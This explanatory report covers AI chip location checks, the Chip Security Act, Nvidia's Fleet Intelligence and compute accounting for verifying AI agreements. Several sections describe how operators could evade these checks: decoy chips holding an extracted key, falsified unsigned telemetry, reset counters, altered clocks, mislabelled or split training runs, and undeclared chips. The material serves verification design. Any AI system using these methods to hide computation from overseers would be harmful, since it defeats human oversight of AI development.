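# Hardware provisions that would let AI chip location checks grow into compute accounting

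## How a chip proves its identity and location

Location verification techniques test where an AI chip is after its sale. Interest in them comes from US export controls on the country's most capable AI chips. Smugglers carry some of these chips across borders anyway, and officials have few ways to find a chip after it has been exported. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported chips to support some kind of location check. Compute accounting is a more ambitious idea that so far exists only in proposals. It would require operators (whoever runs the chips) to account for how they used enough of their chips' capacity to show that no undeclared large training run took place. Both ideas depend on a chip that can sign messages with its own secret key.

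### Accelerators and training compute

An accelerator is a data-centre chip designed for AI arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers from example data, and training compute is the total FLOP it takes.

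Lawmakers use training compute as a rough measure of what a model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for its appeal. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs buildings and a great deal of power. Sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips. Finally, FLOP counts loosely track capability, and nobody has a comparable number for training data or algorithms.

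The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. A single chip would need almost 800 years to reach this threshold if it sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and 10,000 such chips would need about a month.

The proxy has known weaknesses. Training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, while the threshold stays fixed until someone amends it, and some researchers already want to raise it to 10^26. A developer can also evade the threshold by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The larger problem for a verifier is that the compute figure comes from the developer. Ansari found no independent technical means of checking it in the EU, the US or the UK.

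### What happens when a chip starts

Nvidia gives each H100 accelerator its identity during manufacture by burning a unique secret key into fuses on the silicon. Nobody can rewrite the key afterwards, and only one small security processor on the chip has access to it, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study whose researchers intercepted the traffic between an H100 and its driver software. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature was made with the secret key, without learning the secret key itself. Nvidia also signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

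When the chip powers on, it starts by running code stored in read-only memory. This code and the device key make up the root of trust, the small part of the chip that everything else has to rely on. The code first loads firmware, the low-level software that manages the chip, and checks that it carries the maker's signature. Each verified piece then checks the next, in a process called secure boot. On the H100, this sequence runs through several small processors, and any piece with a bad signature is stopped from starting. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), the hardware then blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

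Nvidia says it has authenticated signed firmware on its data-centre GPUs as far back as the V100, but it added the on-chip root of trust only with Hopper, the H100's generation. Hopper also introduced measured boot, in which the chip measures its firmware at startup by computing a hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the code changes. The H100 combines these measurements with its fused secret to produce another key pair, the attestation key, and the device key signs a certificate for it.

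*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes much the same sequence as Nvidia's, with a first bootloader that nobody can alter, signed firmware above it, and identity and attestation keys derived in steps. As on Nvidia's chips, changing the firmware changes every derived key except the stable device identity, so an attack on one firmware version does not expose another version's secrets.

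Attestation is the last step and happens on request. The verifier, whoever is checking the operator's claims, first collects the chip's certificates (five for the H100). It replaces the root certificate with its own copy of Nvidia's, because compromised driver software could supply a false one, and checks with an online Nvidia service that the certificates are still valid. Then it requests the attestation report, which the chip signs with its attestation key. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier compares these hashes with reference values from Nvidia, and a mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

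A valid report therefore shows that the chip is genuine and which software it loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, and Nvidia describes the exchange as typically a one-time event at startup. Nvidia had in mind cloud tenants who want to know what machine they are using before they send it private data. These tenants have no particular need to know where the machine is, and the report does not include its location, a gap that *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also points out.

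### Timing a signed reply

A GPS receiver is an unreliable way to locate an AI chip, because satellite signals often fail to reach the inside of a data centre and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne (2024) compared the available methods and favoured measuring the delay before a chip replies to a message. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

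1. A landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known place, picks a fresh random number, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key in the chip's certificate.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could have been.

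The random number prevents cheating with old answers. If the server reused numbers, an operator could record the chip's replies, leave an ordinary computer near the landmark to play them back, and ship the chip abroad. If the operator could guess the numbers, it could collect the replies in advance. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) therefore requires each challenge to be unique and unpredictable.

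For the distance, light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so

*D* = (*t* / 2) × 200

where *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds and *D* is the maximum distance in kilometres. Halving the time is safe even if the two legs take different routes, because each leg has to cover at least the straight-line distance.

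Brass and Aarne work through an example with real network timings. A chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka with a round-trip time of 9.33 ms, or 4.665 ms one way. At 200 km per millisecond, that puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka. A circle of that radius reaches North Korea but not China. They dismiss North Korea because a chip there would be very unlikely to get a reply to Osaka so quickly.

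Suppose that the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the radius to 4,848 km, so the possible area includes both Japan and much of China. The check cannot rule out that the chip is in China, though it does not prove that it is there. Brass and Aarne would treat this result as grounds for an investigation.

Most errors make the chip seem farther away than it is. Internet traffic often takes detours. One packet from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of about 7,500 km. Seoul and Shanghai are relatively close, yet the average round trip between them took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava. The formula converts 356 ms to a radius of 35,600 km, enough to cover the whole Earth. The time the chip spends on signing also inflates the result. An honest operator may therefore fail a check,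 and the remedy is a nearby landmark with a good connection. Deliberately slowing the replies only makes the circle larger, which does not help an operator if the circle must exclude certain countries.

Making a chip look closer than it is takes more effort. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists dark fibre among the ways to do it. Dark fibre is leased private cable that avoids the congestion and routing delays of the public internet. It cannot defeat the formula above, which already assumes the full speed of light in glass, but it can fool a verifier who has drawn a tighter circle by allowing for ordinary network delays. A radio or laser link through air could defeat the formula, because light travels through air at about 300 km per millisecond. The verifier could use that higher speed to set a limit that no operator can break, but the Tokyo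 chip's radius would then grow to 1,400 km and reach the Chinese mainland. From some trials with real timings, Brass and Aarne guess that the stricter limit might wrongly fail more than half of honest chips.

Some schemes combine timings from many landmarks to estimate where a chip is, and with excellent coverage the better ones have a median error below 10 km. These estimates are easier to manipulate than upper limits on distance. In one experiment that Brass and Aarne cite, attackers who added delay moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In another, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift it by about 700 km. Showing that a chip is outside a restricted country requires only the upper limit, and Brass and Aarne consider this narrower task worth doing as soon as possible.

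Avellar and Grunewald report a working prototype of the method on an existing chip, the H100, and note that Nvidia is developing a tool based on the same principle. The H100 demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

All of this depends on the key staying secret. Someone who copied it out of the chip could install it in a decoy beside the landmark and take the real chip anywhere. Tee and Happel think the key could be extracted with laboratory tools such as focused ion beams, and Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks among those Nvidia's design is not meant to withstand. That limit may be reasonable when a customer rents a GPU from a reputable cloud company, but it is less so when the suspect is the chip's owner, who has plenty of time to take it apart.

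Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of keys. In a trial on 24 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, their test identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and every time when they ran it twice. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, which the formula would convert to a distance of 290,000 km. The verifier therefore has to subtract the expected running time, so an operator who finds a way to run the test faster could move the chip farther away without being detected. The method is still a small proof of concept, and for now the key remains the practical basis of the check.

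### From a location to a count

If the key is safe, a passed check shows that the chip answered from within a given radius at that moment. The landmark does all the timekeeping, so the chip needs no clock, and it does not have to store anything about the exchange. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check does not work on a chip that is switched off or still in its crate, because an unpowered chip cannot reply.

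Suppose an accelerator is checked at noon on Monday and again at noon on Tuesday. Between the checks, it could have performed about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier, sat idle, or been without power, and it would pass both checks in each case. Adding a full attestation report would help only a little, because the report identifies the software the chip loaded but does not record how much work the chip did. More frequent checks would shorten the gaps in which the chip could be off or elsewhere, but they still would not measure its computation.

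According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which itself proposes much fuller governance hardware, the location check needs only a device that can reliably attest to its own identity, though better physical protection of the key would make the result more trustworthy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) sets stricter requirements for chips that are to help verify their operator's compliance with a treaty, for instance by logging traces of their own activity. Those chips would need common security features that are unusually secure and used in particular ways, and the problems involved are partly unsolved.

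Proposals for compute accounting usually name four functions. A secure monotonic counter stores a number that can rise but never fall, even after a loss of power. A tamper-evident usage log records what the chip did, and nobody can alter it without leaving a trace. A secure clock keeps time that the operator cannot adjust unnoticed. Workload attestation is a signed statement of what the chip computed, not just which software it loaded. Some of these functions may have to be in the silicon from the start, and others may be possible to add later. Which of them would a chip need before the exchange now used to report its location could also report a trustworthy count of its computation?

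## What location mandates require a chip to contain

The Chip Security Act is the closest the United States has come to a location mandate. The first version, from May 2025, ordered a study of ways to verify what chips compute. A June 2026 version omits the study and accepts ways of complying that need no function on the chip.

### The bill of May 2025

The original text of the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), dated 15 May 2025, would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require "location verification" on advanced AI chips before export (AGORA, *Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025). The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. It had to use techniques that were feasible at enactment, which in practice meant techniques that worked on chips already in production.

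Licence holders would also have had to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

In a second stage, the Secretary would assess within a year of enactment what mechanisms beyond location verification chips should carry. The assessment would include "workload verification methods", which the bill did not define. The phrase is broad enough to cover workload attestation and also methods that do not rely on the chip's signature. The other named subjects were protection against tampering and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. If the Secretary judged any mechanism appropriate, the Secretary would have to require it on exported chips within two years of completing the assessment.

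The original bill could therefore have led from checking a chip's location to checking its computation. Only the study was certain, though, because the Secretary could have concluded that no method for checking workloads was ready.

### The amendment of June 2026

Workload verification was probably removed from the bill within two months. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text dated 15 July 2025, marks its edits to the original, and the renumbering suggests that it cut both workload verification and the modification of illicitly acquired chips. The same draft was the first to list audits, company certifications and timed pings as acceptable mechanisms.

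Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan included most of this in a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) does not contain the word "workload". The table compares the amendment with the original.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification | Reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted |
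| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| First study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years, then annually for three years |
| Subjects of the study | Tampering, workload verification, modifying illicitly acquired chips, any other appropriate method | Tampering, any other appropriate method |
| If the Secretary finds a mechanism appropriate | Must require it within two years of the study | May require it within two years of the study |

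The change in the main requirement matters because a verifier can find out whether someone has diverted a chip without getting any information from the chip. The amendment names three ways to do it:

- Someone can carry out periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips.
- A company with its headquarters in the US, one of its subsidiaries or another body the Secretary considers reliable can periodically attest that all the chips are accounted for. For the US companies and their subsidiaries, this route depends on continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
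- A trusted landmark server can ping the chip through secure software or firmware, which is the timing check described earlier.

In the second route, "attestation" means a formal statement by a company and involves no signature from the chip. A fourth category lets the Secretary accept other mechanisms that show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not reached a forbidden destination. The Secretary may also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

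Under the Act's rules of construction, nothing in the text directs the Secretary to mandate a location mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware", or to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch (which disables the chip remotely) or geofencing (which stops it working outside an approved area). These rules do not ban such mechanisms, and a further rule preserves the Secretary's enforcement powers under other export law.

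The hardware rule also covers only location mechanisms, so it would not exclude a secure monotonic counter, even one that needed new silicon. The functionality rule is harder to apply. It would clearly cover a counter that shut the chip down at some limit. A counter that only recorded work should be unaffected, although a manufacturer might argue that frequent logging slows the chip and so hinders its capability.

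Finally, the amendment does not direct the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips in the United States. Compute accounting under a treaty would presumably have to cover American data centres too, but an export mandate would give the verifier nothing to use there unless the manufacturer shipped the same firmware to every customer. That could well be cheaper than maintaining two versions.

### Status in December 2026

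In July 2026 legislators moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced the move (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

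Negotiators then had to reconcile the two. On 4 December Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker to approve including the three measures. Her unnamed sources said the measures had undergone "minimal changes" and expected the full package within days. Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, still had to pass the package.

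The final text was not yet public at that point, so it is unconfirmed which clauses of the June amendment survive. The House may also have adopted different wording from the version Huizenga filed. Eastland described the Act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on chips sent abroad. The inventory option suggests that negotiators kept some alternative to pinging the chip. Nothing in her account indicates that workload verification returned.

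### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a software service, Fleet Intelligence, that exporters might use to comply. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an option for customers who wanted to monitor their own GPUs, and stressed then that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026 and is free.

The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on the server housing the GPUs. The agent reads each GPU's power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and errors, along with the condition of the links between GPUs. It sends these readings, called telemetry, to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia designed the service to find faults and idle capacity, and it supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of data-centre GPU.

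On 30 November 2026, Nvidia gave the service a second purpose when it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the US to use it. The stated aim was to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The neoclouds would use the service to show officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, which chips they have and where the chips are.

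Nvidia said the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that the company would also inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It disclosed no penalties for neoclouds that fail to comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia also gave no start date and no precise method for establishing location during an audit. The coverage figure measures adoption, not how well the tool would catch smugglers, who have a strong incentive to leave the agent off diverted chips.

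Fleet Intelligence judges location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* relays an earlier Reuters report that the tool is about as accurate as IP geolocation, which estimates a machine's location from its internet address. Neither account establishes whether the chip signs the reply that Nvidia times. If it does not, the delay locates whatever computer is running the agent, and the GPUs could be somewhere else.

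### Signed identity and unsigned telemetry

Fleet Intelligence handles two kinds of information about a GPU, and only one, the attestation report described earlier, clearly carries the chip's signature. The agent requests the report, and an Nvidia server checks it against the reference values ("golden" measurements in Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*) and returns a pass or a fail. Hopper chips can also sign such reports, but Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

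Usage readings take a different path, shown in a diagram in Nvidia's *Architecture*. They go from the GPU to the driver, the software through which the server controls the GPU, and then through two Nvidia monitoring programs to the agent, which exports them. The diagram shows no step in which the chip signs a reading. Nvidia does not state outright that the readings are unsigned, but it describes chip signatures only for the integrity evidence, and everything after the GPU in the diagram is software on the operator's own server.

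The operator also controls much of the agent's behavior. By default, the agent exports telemetry every minute and runs attestation separately once a day, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*. An operator can lengthen either interval, stop exporting metrics or switch off individual groups of readings. Nvidia's sample configuration leaves out the profiling group. Another setting sets the network address from which the agent fetches most of its GPU readings, so an operator could presumably direct it to a program that supplies fake ones. The agent deletes its local copy of the readings after 24 hours unless the operator chooses a different period.

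A neocloud that runs 1,000 Blackwell GPUs at full load for a day would perform about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. The operator could alter the agent to report the GPUs as nearly idle. That day's attestation would still pass, because the firmware is genuine and the chip's signature does not cover the usage figures. Encrypting the connection to Nvidia would not help, because the operator changes the numbers before they leave the server.

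Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so customers can see exactly what it collects. Because the operator controls the server, it could modify the agent to report false readings even if the code were secret, though that would take more effort. The readings would be much harder to falsify if firmware on the GPU collected and signed them before passing them to the driver.

These limits don't matter for the product Nvidia originally designed, because operators looking for a failing GPU have no reason to deceive themselves. In compute accounting, however, the operator is the one being checked, so an unsigned reading is no more reliable than the operator's word. Even an accurate utilisation figure would show only how busy a GPU was, not how many operations it performed.

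### What compliance would add to a chip

If the June text became law unchanged, an exporter could probably comply without adding anything to a chip that would help a verifier count its computation. For an audit, the inspector needs a list of serial numbers and access to the building. The chip needs no secret key and can be switched off. The same is true when a company states that it still controls its chips.

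A ping requires the chip to hold a secret key, which the H100 already does, and the chip doesn't need to store anything from the exchange. Like the original bill, the main requirement is limited to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, so the first rule is unlikely to require a new kind of counter or clock.

A mandate could still help compute accounting in two other ways, though neither would add a measurement of computation to the chip. The amendment lets the Secretary keep a record of exported chips with the location and current user of each, and accounting for a set of chips requires knowing how many there are. The final rule may also require companies to report failed checks, including those with signs of tampering. This could push manufacturers to protect the secret key better, which would make any later signed record more trustworthy.

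The annual studies could lead to broader requirements. The Secretary must look for "enhancements" to the mechanisms already in use and examine how feasible, costly and easy to defeat they would be. The amendment names tampering as the subject, but the Secretary may add any other method suited to preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. That could include workload verification, for instance to catch a banned company that trains models on rented chips abroad. The case for it would be weaker than under the 2025 bill, which let the Secretary pursue any national security or foreign policy objective, because the amendment's listed purposes mostly concern export compliance, smuggling and the position of US industry.

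This route would also be slow. If the Act became law in December 2026, the final rule on the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and the first study of enhancements by December 2028. The Secretary could then take until December 2030 to require an enhancement. The last of the four studies would be due in December 2031, and a requirement could follow as late as December 2033. Under the original bill's timetable, the deadline for requiring a further mechanism would have been December 2029.

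The Secretary could act before these deadlines or require no enhancement. Any requirement would apply to a chip only when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that reached an overseas data centre in 2028 and stayed there with the same user would therefore not have to meet a standard adopted in 2030.

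## What compute accounting has to prove

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines compute accounting as a verifier establishing how much AI compute an operator used, then checking that declared uses account for a high fraction of it. If the remainder is too small for a large training run, the operator cannot have hidden one on the chips that were counted.

Earlier authors used the term only for the first step, estimating what a customer consumed on a particular cluster (a group of linked chips). In Avellar and Grunewald's version, a cloud company would multiply the number of accelerators each customer used by their peak speed, the seconds they were active and their utilisation (the fraction of peak speed they reached). It would report the totals to export officials or auditors twice a year. An honest report would show how much each listed customer used, but not that the list was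 complete.

### Positive and negative claims

A developer might want to prove that it trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a positive claim because it concerns something that happened. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* outlines a way to support such a claim using a secure processor beside each accelerator. The processor issues a signed receipt for the FLOP that went into each intermediate result, and the receipt is sent with the result to the next chip. The verifier traces the receipts from the finished model back to the random numbers training started from and adds up the FLOP. The receipts have to be detailed enough to prevent double counting. An operator might also do part of the work elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as training data. The paper leaves this problem open but describes it as solvable.

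The verifier needs only the records of that one run, because the claim would still be true if the developer had secretly trained ten other models.

A negative claim is a claim that no run above a certain size took place. To check it, the verifier needs a complete record of every chip in scope, because a forbidden run could have used any chips the record leaves out. The operator therefore has to account for all the work on its declared chips, and the verifier has to know that there are no undeclared chips.

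The test can be written as an inequality. Let *L* be the limit, *F* the FLOP of any declared training run and *U* the FLOP that the operator cannot explain. The negative claim holds if, for every declared run,

*F* + *U* < *L*

*F* and *U* together must be below the limit, because the unexplained work could be a hidden continuation of a declared run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises a similar problem, in which small violations on declared and undeclared chips add up to a large one. It suggests a safety margin, such as halving the threshold for each part of the check.

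Some negative claims require less detail. If a rule covers only training, the verifier has to know only that the chips were running a deployed model (inference) and not training one. It does not have to know which questions the model answered.

### How much a small gap can hide

Take 100,000 accelerators with a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s each (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second) and a utilisation of 40%. Both figures are assumptions, and together they give almost the same sustained speed per chip as the earlier examples. Over a year of 365 days, or 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, the chips perform

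100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

If the operator explains 90% of this, the other 10% could hide a run of about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is twelve times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and also above the 10^26 reporting threshold that a US executive order temporarily set, which *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) cites. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, the operator has to reduce the unexplained share to below about 0.8%, which is the work of 800 chips over the year.

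Higher utilisation tightens the limit, because each unexplained chip-hour can then hold more training.

| Utilisation | FLOP in a year | Largest unexplained share that excludes a 10^25 run | Largest unexplained share that excludes a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 × 10^27 | 0.80% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 1.6 × 10^27 | 0.64% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 2.8 × 10^27 | 0.36% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 3.1 × 10^27 | 0.32% | 3.2% |

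If the verifier measures the gap in chip-hours, it needs the utilisation of the hidden run rather than the fleet average. It cannot observe the hidden run's utilisation, so it should assume a high value. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, developers commonly reach about 50% in training, and utilisation across all kinds of work varies from below 1% to around 90%. The last row of the table is safe however skilled the operator is, provided that the peak speed is right. Chips calculate faster with shorter number formats, and a format that doubled the peak speed would halve every share in the table.

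The table also assumes that no declared run comes near the limit. If the operator has declared a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared compute could have brought that run to 10^25, so at 40% utilisation the permitted gap shrinks to 0.16%. A hidden run could also last more than a year. An operator that left 0.5% unexplained in each of two years would pass the annual test twice but could have completed a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier therefore has to add up the gaps over the longest period a run might last.

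### Chips that could not have joined a run, and chips that did not

An operator can explain the work of some chips in less detail than others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says the operator can show either that chips could not have taken part in a large training run, or that chips capable of taking part were doing something else.

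For the first route, the verifier can exclude most ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards by type. It can also exclude more powerful chips if their connections are slow, because chips that train a model together usually have to exchange large sets of corrections to its internal numbers, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to the outside. At the speed assumed above, one pod alone would need more than six years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors and cameras could check the cabling without seeing any code. But the slow links might also block permitted work with images or video, and new training methods might need less communication.

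Excluding data centres because they are small is riskier. A site with 5,000 accelerators could reach 10^25 FLOP on its own in about two months. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to cover small data centres too.

The second route is for the operator to show what capable chips did. It can show that they were switched off, or declare their work in enough detail for the verifier to repeat randomly chosen parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

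An operator can combine the two routes. If 60,000 of the 100,000 accelerators sit in slow-linked pods, the operator has to account closely for only the other 40,000. The permitted unexplained share of those rises to 2%, which is still the work of 800 chips.

### Chip-hours, operations and labels

Chip-hours are the easiest quantity to measure. Cloud companies already bill by them, and an electricity meter on each server can show when its chips are active. The example fleet provides 876 million chip-hours a year. To calculate how many of these a declared job accounts for, the verifier divides the job's FLOP by the FLOP a chip performs in an hour, a figure that depends on an assumed utilisation.

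This assumption can leave a large run undetected. At 40% utilisation, a declared run of 10^26 FLOP should take about 70 million chip-hours. If the operator actually reached 50%, it needed only 56 million and could have used the other 14 million to perform 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP without leaving a gap in the account. The verifier can guard against this by assuming a high utilisation, but then an honest operator with mediocre software will be unable to explain all its hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests estimating what utilisation is achievable in practice and helping operators reach it.

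Counting operations avoids the guess about utilisation but requires another, about how many calculations the chips repeat. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, so the hardware performs more operations than the model requires. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could exploit the difference. Suppose the verifier allows 1.3 hardware operations for each one the model needs. An operator that declares a run of 10^26 FLOP and recalculates nothing could then use 3 × 10^25 operations for undeclared work. The verifier could refuse any allowance, but honest developers would lose a good deal of efficiency. Inference normally involves no such recalculation, so its counted operations match declared ones more closely.

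The verifier also needs a way to count operations. It could use the chip's performance counters if it could trust them. Otherwise it could estimate operations from power draw, but the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation, the memory traffic, the temperature and the chip's speed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives an upper bound on how much computation an operator could hide given a power record, but calls it an open question how well such measurements can constrain a dishonest operator. The bound becomes much tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work, according to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026).

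Neither chip-hours nor operation counts show what the work was for. Classification labels the work, for example as training or inference, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but compute accounting has little room for error. If the mistakes covered 5% of the example fleet's work, they could conceal 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

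Operators may also disguise training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method that looks for the regular rhythm of training steps in a data centre's power draw. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The only one of eight evasion strategies that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs.

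In small-scale training, the evasion also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If this held for large models, hiding the equivalent of a 10^25 FLOP run would take 1.9 to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the operator would have to leave correspondingly more compute unaccounted for. However, Kimpson and colleagues tested the method on simulated power data against declared inference, so their result does not overturn Ansari's warning that power draw alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

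A detector can instead check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* compares the two approaches. When chips ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the detector for undeclared work was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the training classifier raised no alarm. Both were correct, because the work was undeclared but wasn't training. Under a rule about training, an alarm for undeclared work is only a reason to investigate, but for a complete account it identifies work the operator still has to explain. Neither alarm measures how many FLOP the work took.

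### Five ways to falsify an account

Suppose the verifier relies on records made by the chips. Each record gives the amount, time and type of work, and the run it belongs to. The operator can falsify any of these four details or withhold the whole record, so the account can be false in five ways.

| False account | Example | What the verifier needs | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering a count | A chip performs 10^21 FLOP in a month, and the operator resets the total and claims that the chip was mostly idle | A total that cannot fall | Secure monotonic counter |
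| Leaving out records | The operator deletes every entry for a nine-day job | A history in which missing entries leave a trace | Tamper-evident usage log |
| Moving use to another period | The operator dates December's work to January, so that neither year's total looks too high | Times that the operator cannot alter unnoticed | Secure clock |
| Mislabelling training | The operator records a training run as a climate simulation | Signed evidence of what the chip computed | Workload attestation |
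| Counting one run as several | The operator declares a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP as four runs of 7.5 × 10^24 | Signed evidence of which earlier results each job used | Workload attestation |

An operator who lowers a chip's operation count needs an innocent explanation for the missing operations. The obvious one is that the chip was idle, because neither a location check nor an attestation report can disprove that.

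An operator can hide work by tampering with the chip's clock, even when all the work falls within one accounting period. Suppose a declared job takes ten days, but the operator speeds up the clock so that the log shows twenty. The operator can then use the chip for something else during the ten extra days attributed to the job. This helps the operator most when the verifier counts chip-hours, because a count of operations would still include the extra work.

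Splitting a run is harder to detect because every count, date and label can be accurate. In the table's example, all four jobs are training jobs, and each uses less than 10^25 FLOP. The operator presents them as separate, but each job after the first starts from the model that the previous one produced. Workload attestation would have to cover the data that enters and leaves each job, so that the verifier can connect the four and add up their FLOP. The same applies if the operator divides the run among several data centres that work at the same time and exchange results.

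The five false accounts therefore call for four provisions, because workload attestation addresses two of the accounts. The provisions also support one another. For instance, a log that detects altered entries may still miss the removal of its most recent ones unless a counter records how many there should be. Some guarantees can come from outside the chip. An electricity meter could reveal a busy week missing from the log, although it would not show what the chip was computing.

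### A chip switched off and a chip never declared

If an operator switches off an accelerator for 30 days, its log for that month is blank, just as it would be if the operator had used the chip and deleted the entries. At the assumed speed, the chip could have performed about 10^21 FLOP in that time. That amount is trivial, but 10,000 chips with the same blank month could have completed a run of 10^25 FLOP.

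A secure monotonic counter of operations would show whether the chip did any work during the shutdown. The verifier obtains a signed reading before the shutdown and another after it. If the two are the same, the chip did no counted work in between. The counter has to include all work, whatever software the chip was running. The chip needs no clock for this, because the verifier knows when it requested each reading. If the account is in chip-hours, though, the verifier has to know how long the chip was off. That would require either a clock on the chip that keeps running without main power or outside evidence, such as the data centre's electricity meter.

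The four provisions are therefore enough to account for a chip that was switched off, but not for one that the operator never declared. Even if an undeclared chip had an accurate counter and clock, an intact log and full workload attestation, the verifier would never ask to see them. In the example fleet, 800 undeclared accelerators running for a year would be enough for a 10^25 run, even if the operator explained every operation on the declared chips.

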